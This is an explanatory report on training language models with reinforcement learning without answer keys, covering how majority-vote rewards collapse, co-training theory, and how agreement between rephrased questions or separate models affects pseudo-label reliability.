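# Rewarding a language model for agreement across rephrased questions and separate models

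## Training without an answer key, and how it collapses

Label-free reinforcement learning trains a language model on questions that have no answer key. It developed from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which does need one. In that earlier method, the model attempts a question several times, a program compares each final answer with the key, and the training algorithm changes the model's weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Developers have used this method since about 2024 to make models much better at mathematics and programming. The key is the expensive part because people have to write and check the answers, and they haven't done so for a great many questions.

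Label-free methods compute the reward from the model's own output instead of an answer key. The most common method has the model attempt each question several times and treats the majority answer as correct. This works well at first, but in many runs accuracy then falls sharply, often to near zero, while the reward stays high. Researchers call this collapse. One line of work tries to prevent it by still rewarding agreement but changing what the model has to agree with, for instance its own answer to a reworded question or a different model's answer.

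### Rewards from an answer key

A rollout is one complete attempt by a model at a question, ending in a final answer. The model produces a group of rollouts for each question (eight in several of the experiments below), choosing words with some randomness so that the attempts differ. The prompt asks for the final answer in a LaTeX box so that a program can find it. A rollout earns a reward of 1 if its boxed answer matches the key and 0 otherwise.

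Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Zhihong Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, turns these rewards into a change in the model. It compares each rollout with the rest of its group and computes a number called the advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens (words or fragments of words) in the rollout, and a negative one lowers it. Every token in a rollout gets the same advantage, whether it is part of the reasoning or the boxed answer. To keep updates small, the algorithm limits the gain from changing a token's probability in one update and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are.

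A running example in this report asks for m + n, where m/n is 3 + 1/(3 + 1/(3 + 1/3)) written in lowest terms. The fraction is 109/33, so the answer is 142. Suppose three of eight rollouts end in 142, four end in 109 because they stop at the numerator, and one ends in 43 because it stops a layer too early. With an answer key, the three correct rollouts get a reward of 1 and the other five get 0. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each correct rollout therefore gets an advantage of 0.625/0.484, or +1.29, and each wrong one gets −0.375/0.484, or −0.77. The update pushes the model towards 142.

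### Replacing the key with a vote

Without an answer key, the simplest substitute is a majority vote, which picks the most common final answer in the group, even if it has less than half the votes. Training treats this answer, called the pseudo-label, as correct, though nobody has checked it. In the example, the pseudo-label is 109, with four of the eight votes. Half the group now earns a reward of 1, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the advantages are as follows.

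| Final answer | Rollouts | Advantage with the key | Advantage with the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 142 (correct) | 3 | +1.29 | −1.00 |
| 109 | 4 | −0.77 | +1.00 |
| 43 | 1 | −0.77 | −1.00 |

The update now pushes the three correct rollouts down instead of up. The same eight rollouts set the label and were then rewarded for matching it, which this report calls self-voting. The update makes 109 a little more likely, so 109 is also a little more likely to win the next vote on this question.

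Yuxin Zuo and colleagues set out this reward in *TTRL* (2025), where they trained models directly on the unlabelled questions of a test. Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues studied the same kind of self-training in 2025, and the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes their finding as an initial improvement followed by collapse. The initial improvement can be large. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-voting alone raised a small mathematics model, Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B, from 32.7% to 73.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Self-voting can work this well because it gives the same rewards as an answer key on every question where the most common answer is right.

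GRPO gives each rollout that matches the pseudo-label a larger advantage when fewer rollouts match it. If a fraction f of the group matches, each matching rollout gets an advantage of √((1 − f)/f), a formula that *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) uses to explain why errors grow. When seven of eight rollouts agree, each of the seven gets +0.38. When only two agree and the other six all differ from one another, the two get +1.73 each. Labels with such weak support turn up on hard questions, where answers scatter.

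The same arithmetic penalizes rollouts that disagree with the majority, even when they are correct. If seven rollouts give a wrong answer and one gives the right answer, the correct rollout gets an advantage of −2.65, the largest in magnitude in the group. Once all eight agree, every reward equals the mean, so the advantage is zero and the reward can no longer move the model off that answer.

Some label-free methods don't use a vote. An entropy reward doesn't depend on what the answers are, and rises as the model's next-token probabilities concentrate on fewer tokens. A self-certainty reward works in nearly the same way, rising as those probabilities move further from a uniform distribution over all tokens.

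### What collapse looks like

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, once with each of the three label-free rewards on DAPO-14k, a set of about 14,000 mathematics questions. For each run, they tested a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from before the collapse and one from after it. The tests included mathematics, two programming benchmarks (LiveCodeBench and CRUX) and MMLU-Pro, which asks multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

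| Benchmark | Self-voting | Entropy reward | Self-certainty reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.4 → 2.8 | 76.6 → 2.8 | 68.4 → 2.8 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 64.06 → 4.85 | 82.79 → 2.35 | 44.81 → 3.34 |
| AMC (contest problems) | 40.81 → 1.36 | 43.37 → 3.46 | 35.39 → 2.71 |
| LiveCodeBench | 26.16 → 24.36 | 26.35 → 18.60 | 25.88 → 14.22 |
| CRUX | 53.00 → 52.75 | 50.75 → 31.75 | 50.12 → 8.12 |
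| MMLU-Pro | 51.06 → 50.19 | 50.22 → 28.13 | 48.84 → 29.71 |

The three rewards lead to the same result on mathematics but not on other subjects. The self-voting model lost almost all its accuracy on MATH500 but less than one point on MMLU-Pro, and its programming scores hardly changed.

Self-voting had gained little even before the collapse. The untrained model already scored 71.2% on MATH500, and self-voting had added about two points by the earlier checkpoint, while training with the real key on the same questions reached 83.6%. *Co-rewarding* also gives these pre-collapse scores as the baselines' results in its main comparison. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states that it reports the best checkpoint on a validation set for baselines that collapse late. This is generous to the baselines, but choosing the checkpoint requires questions with known answers. Someone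 with no answer key would not know when to stop training, so readers of a claim about label-free training should ask how the checkpoint was chosen.

A rising reward does not show that the model is improving. Ye and colleagues recorded every final answer during a self-voting run on Qwen3-1.7B-Base. The mean training reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 (the total seems to include a point for correct formatting, so 2 would be the maximum), while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the last 50 steps, practically every rollout on every question ended in the answer "1". About 2.4% of the training questions have 1 as their correct answer, so the final accuracy is what a model would get by answering 1 to everything.

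### Correct working, wrong box

A model that has collapsed at mathematics can still pass a multiple-choice test, apparently because it can still reason correctly even when its final answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues print the collapsed self-voting model's answer to the fraction question above. The model simplifies the expression layer by layer, reaches 109/33, and writes that m + n is 109 + 33 = 142. In the next line it states that m + n is 0 and puts 0 in the box. Ye and colleagues show a similar case from algebra, in which their model correctly finds the vertical asymptotes of a curve at −2/3 and −1, adds them to get −5/3, and then gives the answer as 1.

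Zhang and colleagues propose that self-voting makes the answer format collapse but leaves the working largely intact. A rollout can earn its reward by putting an agreed string in the box, regardless of the working above it. The programming benchmarks and MMLU-Pro do not read answers out of a box, so the habit does little harm to the model's scores there. They say only that this "may be" the reason, and their evidence is a pattern in test scores plus some examples. The self-voting model's responses also shrank to short outputs during training, so the working was affected too.

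Ye and colleagues tested this more directly. They found that answer tokens drifted sharply from the reference model during training, while reasoning tokens drifted much more slowly. They then changed the algorithm so that the reward could alter only the reasoning tokens before the answer, and training stayed stable. It was also stable when a quarter of the reward signal reached the answer tokens, but at half, accuracy gradually decayed, and at three quarters, the run collapsed quickly. This is good evidence that the damage starts in the answer tokens.

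They give two reasons why it enters there. First, the KL penalty adds up over tokens, so it is small for changing an answer of one or two tokens and large for changing several hundred tokens of reasoning. Second, the model uses the same weights for every question. In their simplified mathematical treatment, an update that makes "1" more likely after one question makes it slightly more likely after all of them. "1" then gets more votes on other questions, which leads to more updates of the same kind. An answer that gets ahead by chance can spread this way over the whole training set, and once it has, the advantages are zero and the model stops changing.

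Entropy and self-certainty rewards fail differently. On the same fraction question, the entropy-trained model of Zhang and colleagues also reaches 109/33, but then keeps adding layers to the fraction under the heading "Simplify the next fraction" until it hits the length limit. The self-certainty model produces paragraph after paragraph about understanding mathematical concepts. Both rewards measure how predictable each token is, and repetitive text is easy to predict. A model that repeats itself on mathematics also does so on programming and general knowledge, which explains the drop from 50.12% to 8.12% on CRUX.

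A general benchmark such as MMLU-Pro is a poor way to detect collapse during self-voting, because its scores will look fine. A better sign is a drop in the number of different final answers across a batch of unrelated questions. Ye and colleagues saw this number fall rapidly at the moment of collapse, and counting it requires no answer key.

The collapse is milder with a stronger starting model. When Ye and colleagues ran self-voting on Qwen3-14B-Base for ten passes over the data, accuracy rose from 76.31% to a peak of 79.77%, then fell to 75.09%. It did not crash to zero, but the model finished slightly worse than it began.

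### Wrong majorities on hard questions

Self-voting can fail obviously, by collapsing the model onto a single answer. It also does less obvious damage on individual questions, which several 2026 studies have tried to measure.

One problem is that the most common answer is often wrong. Liao and colleagues found that, across benchmarks, the share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty. Du, Huang and Li (2026), in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the vote then discards correct answers. In their example, the wrong answer gets seven votes and the correct one gets four, so the four correct rollouts earn nothing. They also point out that rollouts from one model are not independent, so agreement among eight of them is weaker evidence than agreement among eight separate solvers.

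A larger vote makes the label more reliable only if the model favours the right answer overall. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two ways a vote can go wrong. The sample can be unlucky, so that the winning answer isn't the one the model favours overall, or the model can favour a wrong answer. The paper analyses the case of two possible answers, where each rollout is independently correct with probability ρ. If ρ is at least 1/2 + γ, a vote among m rollouts gives a wrong label with probability at most e^(−2mγ²). If ρ is at most 1/2 − γ, that probability is at least 1 − e^(−2mγ²).

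With 101 rollouts, the label is wrong at most 13% of the time if ρ = 0.6, but at least 87% of the time if ρ = 0.4. More rollouts reduce errors due to chance, but when the model prefers a wrong answer, they push the error rate closer to 100%. The paper concludes that without outside supervision, one generally cannot tell that this has happened.

Ye and colleagues increased the group from 8 rollouts to 64 in a version of their method that rewards each answer by its share of the vote. The average score across their benchmarks rose from 34.38% to 34.42%, and the time per training step rose from 54 seconds to 272.

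Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked individual questions while models trained with self-voting on the test questions themselves. In their summary figures, the models could already solve 44.5% of the questions reliably before training. They learned to solve 0.7% that they could not solve before, and got worse on 21.6% that they could solve at the start. Lin and colleagues infer that most of the headline gain from self-voting is sharpening, meaning that the model comes to give an answer reliably when it already gave that answer some of the time.

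How bad this is depends heavily on the model. On MATH-500, performance got worse on 53.8% of questions for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, which could already solve most of the set. Worryingly for practitioners, the Llama model's average score still rose in that study, from 43.9% to 52.1%, because gains on some questions hid the losses on others.

Collapse repeats the mechanism in the worked example many times. Early in training the votes are unsettled, and the winning answer to a question often changes from one step to the next. For the Llama model on MATH-500, the correct answer made up 41.1% of the samples during this phase and 3.3% once the votes had settled. Lin and colleagues call the early phase the extinction window, because a question rarely recovers if its correct answer disappears from the rollouts during this time. GRPO can only reinforce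 answers the model produces, so an answer that no longer appears in any rollout cannot earn a reward. Lin and colleagues suggest tracking how often the winning answers change, which again requires no answer key. That rate falls before test accuracy visibly does.

There is some evidence, however, that a run can recover correct answers that were missing at the start, at least when the algorithm does not reinforce the majority's answer directly. Ye and colleagues tracked 3,795 cases in which none of the first eight rollouts was correct. Under their method, which shields the answer tokens, the model eventually produced at least one correct rollout in about 65% of them. Some of these successes are bound to be luck, because the count is cumulative over repeated attempts. But cumulative average accuracy on the same cases reached about 49%, which luck does not easily explain.

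### Four other places to get the label

All of these failures involve the same closed loop, in which the model's rollouts on a question produce the label that those same rollouts have to match. The pseudo-label can instead come from a second source. One option is to rephrase the question and use the model's majority answer to each version as the label for the other. Another is a slow teacher, a copy of the model whose weights are a running average of the learner's, so it lags behind the learner's latest behavior. A third is a separately trained model, which answers the question itself and makes its own mistakes. The last is a program that recomputes the steps in a rollout, with answers that match its output getting more weight in the vote.

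## When agreement is evidence of a correct answer

A second source helps only if it and the learner tend to agree on right answers more than on wrong ones. Researchers studied this problem long before they trained language models this way, in work on co-training, where two learners label data for each other. They found conditions under which agreement implies accuracy, and also showed how two learners can agree perfectly and both be useless, which is close to what happens when a model collapses.

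### Two descriptions of the same web page

In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) wanted a program that could sort university web pages into types, such as faculty pages and course home pages. Labelling pages by hand was slow, but unlabelled pages were plentiful. Each page also had two separate descriptions, or views: the words on the page and the words in links to it from other pages.

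One view can supply labels for the other. A link with the words "my advisor" probably leads to a faculty page. A program can collect the pages behind such links, label them as faculty pages, and train a classifier on their text. That classifier will recognize other faculty pages, and the links to those pages become new training data for the link classifier.

Blum and Mitchell assume that each view is sufficient, meaning that it could be used alone to classify every page correctly, given enough labelled examples. They also assume that the views are independent given the label. For example, if we know that a page is a course home page, the words on it must give no further information about the words in links to it. This is somewhat plausible because different people usually write the page and the links.

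They tested the method on 1,051 pages from four computer science departments, 22% of which were course home pages. The classifiers started with 12 labelled pages, three of them course pages. In each of 30 rounds, each classifier scored a small random pool of pages and picked the one it rated most likely to be a course page and the three it rated least likely. It then added those pages to the training set with the labels it had given them. The table shows error rates on 263 test pages, averaged over five random splits of the data.

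| Training | Page words | Link words | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 labelled pages only | 12.9% | 12.4% | 11.1% |
| Co-training | 6.2% | 11.6% | 5.0% |

Co-training halved the error of the page classifier but barely helped the link classifier, possibly because links contain so few words. The experiment used one data set and one type of page, and Blum and Mitchell call the results preliminary.

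In this experiment, each classifier trained on all the new labels, including its own. Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, note that many later versions train each classifier only on labels from the other, which reduces the risk of overfitting. Decoupling applies the same idea to label-free reinforcement learning by not letting the rollouts being rewarded also decide the pseudo-label.

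### Why a poor classifier can be a good teacher

Blum and Mitchell also prove that, under their assumptions, a classifier only slightly better than guessing can be used to train an accurate one. Suppose 22% of all pages are course pages, and the word "handouts" appears on 10% of all pages, 60% of which are course pages. A rule that labels a page as a course page whenever it contains "handouts" misses 73% of course pages and wrongly includes 5% of the others.

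These labels are poor, but a learner that tolerates random noise can average out their errors given enough pages. This works because, among course pages, whether the word "handouts" appears is independent of the wording of the links, so the wrong labels act as random noise in training the link classifier. The proof requires the two error rates to add up to less than 1, and here they add up to 0.78.

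Without independence, the noise can have a pattern. If the rule tended to miss course pages whose links said "seminar", the link classifier would learn that "seminar" means "not a course page". More data would then reinforce this mistake.

### Why low disagreement can mean low error

The simplest guarantee concerns questions with two possible answers. Suppose one source is wrong with probability a, another is wrong with probability b, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

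disagreement = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) = a + b − 2ab

Subtracting a from the disagreement rate leaves b(1 − 2a), which is zero or more as long as a is at most 1/2. Subtracting b instead leaves a(1 − 2b), which is zero or more as long as b is at most 1/2. So when both error rates are at most 1/2, the disagreement rate is at least as large as either one. This is useful because disagreement can be measured without an answer key. If two such sources disagree on 5% of questions, neither is wrong on more than 5%.

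The condition that both error rates are at most 1/2 is needed because reversing every answer from both sources leaves their disagreement unchanged. Error rates of 0.1 and 0.2 give a disagreement of 0.26, and so do error rates of 0.9 and 0.8. Without the condition, we cannot tell from the disagreement rate whether both sources are good or both are systematically wrong.

Sources can also agree by always giving the same answer, a problem that matters more for reinforcement learning. Two sources that output 0 for every question never disagree, but they are wrong whenever the answer is 1. Co-training assumes the sources are independent given the label, so the argument has to hold separately for questions whose answer is 0 and questions whose answer is 1. On the second group both sources are always wrong, which is worse than chance, so the guarantee does not cover them. This can happen even when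 overall accuracy is good, since a classifier that never identifies a course page is wrong on only 22% of the pages in Blum and Mitchell's data.

Blum and Mitchell point out that, under their assumptions, two classifiers can always agree in only four ways. They can both always be right, always be wrong, always answer "yes", or always answer "no". This follows from independence, because any text found on a course page can occur with any link text found on a course page. Classifiers that always agree must therefore give one answer for all course pages and one answer for all other pages, and each of those answers can be "yes" or "no".

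Unlabelled data can thus reduce a huge number of possible classifiers to four, but it cannot choose among the four. That choice requires a starting classifier that already does better than chance. Blum and Mitchell require this classifier to mark a reasonable share of pages as course pages, and a marked page must be noticeably more likely than average to be one. A classifier that marks every page fails this test because its marked pages are no more likely than average to be course pages, and one that marks no pages fails because it provides no positive examples.

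The model that ended up answering "1" to every mathematics question had become the equivalent of a constant classifier. It started with real mathematical ability, so initial ability alone does not keep a model from drifting to a constant answer when training rewards only agreement.

### Questions with many possible answers

Most mathematics questions have far more than two possible answers, so two sources can both be wrong and still disagree. This makes agreement better evidence of a correct answer than it is for two-answer questions, provided that wrong sources tend to give different answers.

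If two sources are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right on 49% of questions and both are wrong on 9%. If their answers match in 10% of the cases where both are wrong, they agree on a wrong answer for only 0.9% of questions. Agreed answers are then right about 98% of the time (0.49/0.499).

Suppose two sources are each right on 70% of questions, fail on exactly the same questions, and give the same wrong answer on 90% of those failures. They agree on the right answer for 70% of questions and on a wrong answer for 27%. An agreed answer is therefore right 0.70/0.97 of the time, or about 72%, which is hardly better than the 70% from one source alone.

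| When the sources fail | Wrong answers match | Questions with agreement | Agreed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10% | 50% | 98% |
| Independently | 90% | 57% | 86% |
| On the same questions | 10% | 73% | 96% |
| On the same questions | 90% | 97% | 72% |

The pair whose agreement is least reliable also agrees most often, so a high agreement rate is not a sign that a scheme is working. The rate could be high because both sources are excellent or because they are copies of the same mediocre one.

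In this example, failing on the same questions does limited damage if the two sources give different wrong answers. The greater danger is a wrong answer that both are likely to give. In the fraction question, for example, one solver could stop at the numerator and answer 109, and another could easily do the same. A slip in long division could produce almost any number, so two solvers would rarely get the same one.

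Agreement can also be much weaker evidence on hard questions than it is on average. Suppose two sources are always right on the easy half of a data set and right 40% of the time on the hard half, which again makes 70% overall. Suppose also that their errors on any given question are independent and that, when both are wrong, they give the same answer half the time. Agreed answers are then right about 87% of the time overall, but only 47% of the time on the hard half, where the learner has the most to gain.

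### Weaker assumptions than independence

Full independence is a strong assumption. Blum and Mitchell themselves remark that their theorem could be read as a reason to find it implausible, because independence would make learning from unlabelled data so easy. Later work tried to prove similar guarantees under weaker assumptions.

*PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training* (Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, 2002) kept the independence assumption but extended the disagreement bound to any fixed number of labels. Its argument is that if two sources are independent given the label, any information their outputs share must come from the label. So if their outputs vary but agree most of the time, both sources must track the label closely.

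Their bound applies to each label separately. Suppose one source disagrees with the other on a fraction d of the questions that the other gives label i. With enough data to ignore sampling error, the first source's error rate on those questions is at most d/(1 − 2d). If d is 5%, the error rate is at most 5.6%. The bound requires d to be below one half for every label, so it doesn't cover a pair that always outputs 0, which provides no evidence about any other label.

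The bound also covers sources that sometimes give no answer, in which case it applies only to errors among the answers given. This supports training only on the labels a source is confident about.

Even when the condition holds, agreement identifies the labels only up to a permutation. Two classifiers that have both swapped "course page" and "other page" agree just as well as two correct ones, so it takes a few labelled examples to tell the two cases apart. The closest equivalent in mathematics is a shared misreading. For example, two models that always report the numerator m when a question asks for m + n would agree perfectly with each other.

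In *Bootstrapping*, Abney (2002) relaxed independence to weak dependence, under which a fact about one view may make a feature of the other view less likely, but only by a limited factor. Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004) explain in *Co-Training and Expansion* that this is still a strong condition. If a classifier is confident about even a small group of course pages, a good learner trained on the other view of that group will recognize almost all course pages in a single step.

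Balcan and her co-authors need only a property they call expansion. Consider the course pages that each of the two classifiers already recognizes. Expansion requires, for some fixed ε above zero:

P(exactly one recognizes the page) ≥ ε × min(P(both do), P(neither does))

One classifier can provide new training labels for the other only on pages that exactly one of them recognizes. Expansion guarantees that such pages remain until the classifiers have covered almost all pages. In one example, page texts fall into clusters, and each cluster occurs with only three clusters of link texts. Page text and link text are then strongly dependent, but labels can still spread from cluster to cluster if the clusters are well connected.

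In exchange, Balcan and colleagues need a stronger assumption about the learners, whose classifiers must never be confident and wrong. Each view must still be sufficient. They also studied what happens when a fraction of examples have views that point to different labels. In their approximate analysis, the number of correct labels grows exponentially at first, while a few wrong ones are added. Once few examples remain to be labeled correctly, the wrong labels catch up. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, overall accuracy rises to a peak and then falls. Their simulations on artificial data showed the same pattern.

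This resembles the rise and fall of accuracy in self-voting, although the mechanism is different. A second view does not remove the problem of knowing when to stop training, because a small error rate can undo the gains if training continues.

### Learners that differ without separate views

The assumptions so far concern the data. Wang and Zhou (2007), in *Analyzing Co-training Style Algorithms*, found that two learners can help each other even when both see exactly the same input, if the learners are different enough. This is the most relevant result for two language models answering the same question.

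Their setting has l correctly labelled examples and two classifiers trained on them, whose error rates are at most a and b, both below 1/2. The first classifier labels u new examples, and the second trains on these together with the original l. Let d be the rate at which the retrained second classifier disagrees with the first. Under some further conditions on the amounts of data, the new limit on the second classifier's error is:

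new limit = b − (u/l) × (d − a), or zero if this is negative

The limit improves only when d is larger than a, which means the second classifier must disagree with its teacher more often than the teacher may be wrong. Copying the teacher doesn't improve the limit.

Their experiments support this. They paired a support vector machine (a standard type of classifier) with one of two partners, using the words of Blum and Mitchell's web pages and starting from 12 labelled pages. With a small neural network, the initial disagreement was 1.8%, and the support vector machine's error fell from 13.7% to 12.3% over 50 rounds. With a naive Bayes classifier, the initial disagreement was 6.9%, and the error fell from 13.7% to 9.7%. The two partners started with similar error rates, 13.9% and 13.3%, so the greater difference between the paired learners is a reasonable explanation for the larger gain with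 naive Bayes.

The two learners become more alike as each trains on the other's labels. Wang and Zhou prove that with enough exchanged labels, the two end up almost identical. The learners are then likely to make the same errors, and further training can reinforce those errors. In their 2017 paper, Wang and Zhou add that co-training without disagreement degenerates into self-training, in which a model learns from its own labels. In self-voting, a model learns from its own labels from the first step.

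Their results on a tic-tac-toe data set show that agreement can be misleading. Starting from 20 labelled examples, two classifiers disagreed on 19.7% of examples. After 50 rounds they disagreed on only 8.4%, but their error rates had moved from about 43% to just 42%. Because both error rates were below one half, a disagreement of 8.4% would have guaranteed error rates below 8.4% if the errors had been independent. Two independent classifiers that were each wrong 42% of the time would have disagreed on about 49% of examples, so these two had mostly learned to make the same mistakes.

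### Rewards that discount constant answers

The same difficulty comes up when someone wants to pay people for forecasts before the outcome is known. *Water from Two Rocks* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) shows that this problem and co-training are essentially the same. In its example, two forecasters predict whether a startup will succeed, one using facts about the company and the other using a survey of amateur investors. If they are paid for agreeing, both could forecast success every time and collect the full payment. Kong and Schoenebeck call this the "naive agreement" problem.

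They solve it by subtracting the agreement that would occur anyway. The simplest version of the payment, which comes from earlier work, is:

payment = agreement on the same question − agreement on different questions

The score is how often two sources agree on the same question minus how often their answers match across different questions. Two sources that always answer 0 score 0, because both rates are 100%. Two independent sources that are each right 90% of the time on balanced yes-or-no questions score 0.32, because they agree 82% of the time on the same question and 50% of the time across different questions. Kong and Schoenebeck's own measure extends this to probability forecasts and estimates the mutual information between the two sources (how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other). They prove that the best possible predictors from each view maximize it. Under a mild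 extra condition, every other maximum is a relabelled version of those predictors.

For open-ended mathematics, this correction would change little early in training, because different questions rarely have the same correct answer. It would start to matter when the model gave the same answer to unrelated questions, as it does in a collapse.

However, the correction does not deal with shared errors. If two sources both answer 109 to the fraction question and then share a different mistake on the next question, they are rewarded as if both answers were right. Kong and Schoenebeck's proof still assumes that the sources are independent given the true answer, which rules out this case.

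They also identify a problem with any source that directly outputs a label. If the second source gives a noisy version of the correct answer, a learner can maximize their measure by predicting either the correct answer or the source's own output, including its mistakes. The data are equally consistent with both, so the trainer needs outside information, such as a restriction on what the learner can represent, to get the first result. A model rewarded for matching another model's answers is in a similar position, because it can earn the reward by learning that model's habits.

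### Which assumptions the four sources meet

None of the four second sources provides two views in Blum and Mitchell's sense. The label "course page" applies to many different pages, and once that label is known, a page's text may reveal little more about its links. A mathematics question and its rewording describe the same fraction, so they share far more than the answer 142. The two sources may still make different errors. This property is weaker than having independent views, but it is the one the disagreement bound uses.

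All four schemes also lack the small set of correct labels that co-training normally starts from, so they rely on the model already tending towards the right answer. Where the model tends towards a wrong answer, a second source with the same tendency meets none of these conditions, and rewarding agreement reinforces the mistake.

A reworded question usually still contains the information needed to reach the original answer, as long as whoever rewrites it does not change a number or drop a condition. But the same weights answer both versions, so only errors that depend on the wording have a chance of being independent. Rewording may correct a misreading caused by an odd phrase, but a model that does not know the method will not know it for either version.

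A slow teacher meets the fewest of these conditions. It gets the same question as the learner and starts training identical to it, so at first the two make the same errors, apart from random variation in sampling. If the learner stops changing, the teacher catches up with it. The theory therefore gives little reason to expect new information from a slow teacher, and any benefit has to come from its delay.

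A separately trained model also receives the same input as the learner, so the relevant result is Wang and Zhou's analysis of learners that differ without separate views. In *Co-RL*, Yang, Bian and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to language models and treat decoupling and different errors as separate requirements. Taking labels from another model stops the learner from rewarding its own vote, but two models that behave almost identically can still reinforce the same wrong answers. They recommend pairing models from different families, which differ in architecture, pretraining data and later training. They also found that, before training, errors overlapped less between families than within one. Even models from different families can learn the same misconception, though, because developers train most models on similar text.

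An executed program comes closest to a source whose errors are independent of the model's, but only for some kinds of mistake. It doesn't make arithmetic slips, but it isn't sufficient on its own, because a model first has to turn the question or the written reasoning into code. If that code stops at the numerator, the program will return 109 every time, and its agreement with the rollouts will be as misleading as agreement between two models.

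## What changes when the label comes from elsewhere

The co-training results describe two sources at a fixed moment. In reinforcement learning the learner keeps changing, and often the source does too, so a narrow majority for a wrong answer can grow into a unanimous one. In *Co-RL*, a method in which two models take their labels from each other's majority votes, Yang and colleagues give equations for this process on a single question, which show what a second source can correct and what it can make worse.

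### One model labelling its own answers

Let p be the probability that a rollout on some question ends in the correct answer. Yang and colleagues treat all wrong answers as one answer, which therefore has probability 1 − p. They follow the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when p is 1/2 and grows without limit as p approaches 1. If C of the K rollouts in a group are correct, one GRPO update changes the log-odds by

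change = ± η × √(C(K − C))/K

where η is the learning rate. The sign is plus if the label is the correct answer and minus if it is wrong. The square-root term equals the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the update is largest when the group splits evenly and zero when every rollout agrees.

In the fraction question, three of the eight rollouts end in the correct answer, 142, so the term is √15/8, or 0.484. The learner's own vote picks 109, which lowers the log-odds of the correct answer by 0.484η. If a second source had supplied 142 as the label, the same rollouts would have raised the log-odds by the same amount. The basic argument for decoupling is that the label determines the direction of the update, while the learner's rollouts affect only its size.

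Under self-voting, the same group decides both. Averaging over all the groups of three rollouts that a model might produce gives

d(log-odds)/dt = √2 η p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where t counts updates. Every factor except the last is positive, so the expected update has the sign of p − 1/2. A model that starts above 1/2 moves towards 1, and a model that starts below 1/2 moves towards 0. Yang and colleagues prove the same for any odd group size of three or more.

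In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove that, for any number of different answers, self-voting converges to whichever answer was most common at the start, right or wrong. Their proof assumes that the vote picks the same answer in every round, which needs a large group. Lin and colleagues found that early winners often change, so this assumption can fail for groups of practical size.

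He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics questions, one at a time, for 100 passes each. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two questions and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in the answer it already gave. They used an entropy reward, so the result supports the general pattern but does not test the voting equation.

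### Two models labelling each other

Now suppose that models A and B answer the same question, and that each takes its label from the other's majority vote. Yang and colleagues derive

dp_A/dt = q(p_A) × φ(p_B)

dp_B/dt = q(p_B) × φ(p_A)

Here φ(p) = 2V(p) − 1, where V(p) is the probability that a majority vote is correct when each rollout is correct with probability p. φ(p) runs from −1, when the vote is always wrong, to +1, when it is always right, and is 0 at p = 1/2. The factor q(p) sets the speed. It is positive for p strictly between 0 and 1 and shrinks near both ends, because a model that nearly always gives the same answer produces few mixed groups to learn from.

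Since q is always positive, A improves exactly when B's vote is more likely right than wrong, however bad A's own vote is. The same holds for B with the roles swapped.

Yang and colleagues prove that both models end up right if p_A + p_B starts above 1, and both end up wrong if it starts below 1. If it is exactly 1, both drift to 1/2, which is an unstable equilibrium. So when one model starts above 1/2 and the other below, both end up on the side of the model that started further from 1/2. That model's vote gives the other more consistent labels, and its own rollouts vary less, so it changes more slowly.

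The proof compares F(p_A) and F(p_B), where F(p) is the integral of φ/q from 1/2 to p. F is zero at 1/2, rises in both directions and has the same value at p and 1 − p, so it measures how far a model is from being undecided. Along any path, F(p_A) and F(p_B) both change at the rate φ(p_A)φ(p_B). Their difference therefore stays constant during training, and the model that starts further from 1/2 remains further from it. If the models disagree, the less certain one must reach 1/2 first and cross to the other's side. After that, both votes are for the same answer and both models move towards it.

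With three rollouts per group, F equals 1/s − 4 − 2 ln(4s) up to a constant factor, where s = p(1 − p). The table uses this formula to follow three starting points.

| Start (p_A, p_B) | Each model uses its own vote | Each model uses the other's vote |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.2) | A right, B wrong | Both right |
| (0.6, 0.3) | A right, B wrong | Both wrong |
| (0.3, 0.4) | Both wrong | Both wrong |

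At the starting point (0.9, 0.2), F is 9.15 for A and 3.14 for B, a difference of 6.01. When B reaches 1/2, its F is zero, so F for A must be 6.01, which puts p_A at about 0.86. By then A has lost about four percentage points and B has gained thirty, and from then on both improve.

From (0.6, 0.3), B is wrong and more certain than A. A falls to 1/2 by the time B has risen to only about 0.32, and then both fall to 0. Self-voting would have kept A right, so exchanging labels loses a correct answer. From (0.3, 0.4), both votes favour the wrong answer throughout, so no exchange between the two models can help.

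### The region of joint error grows too

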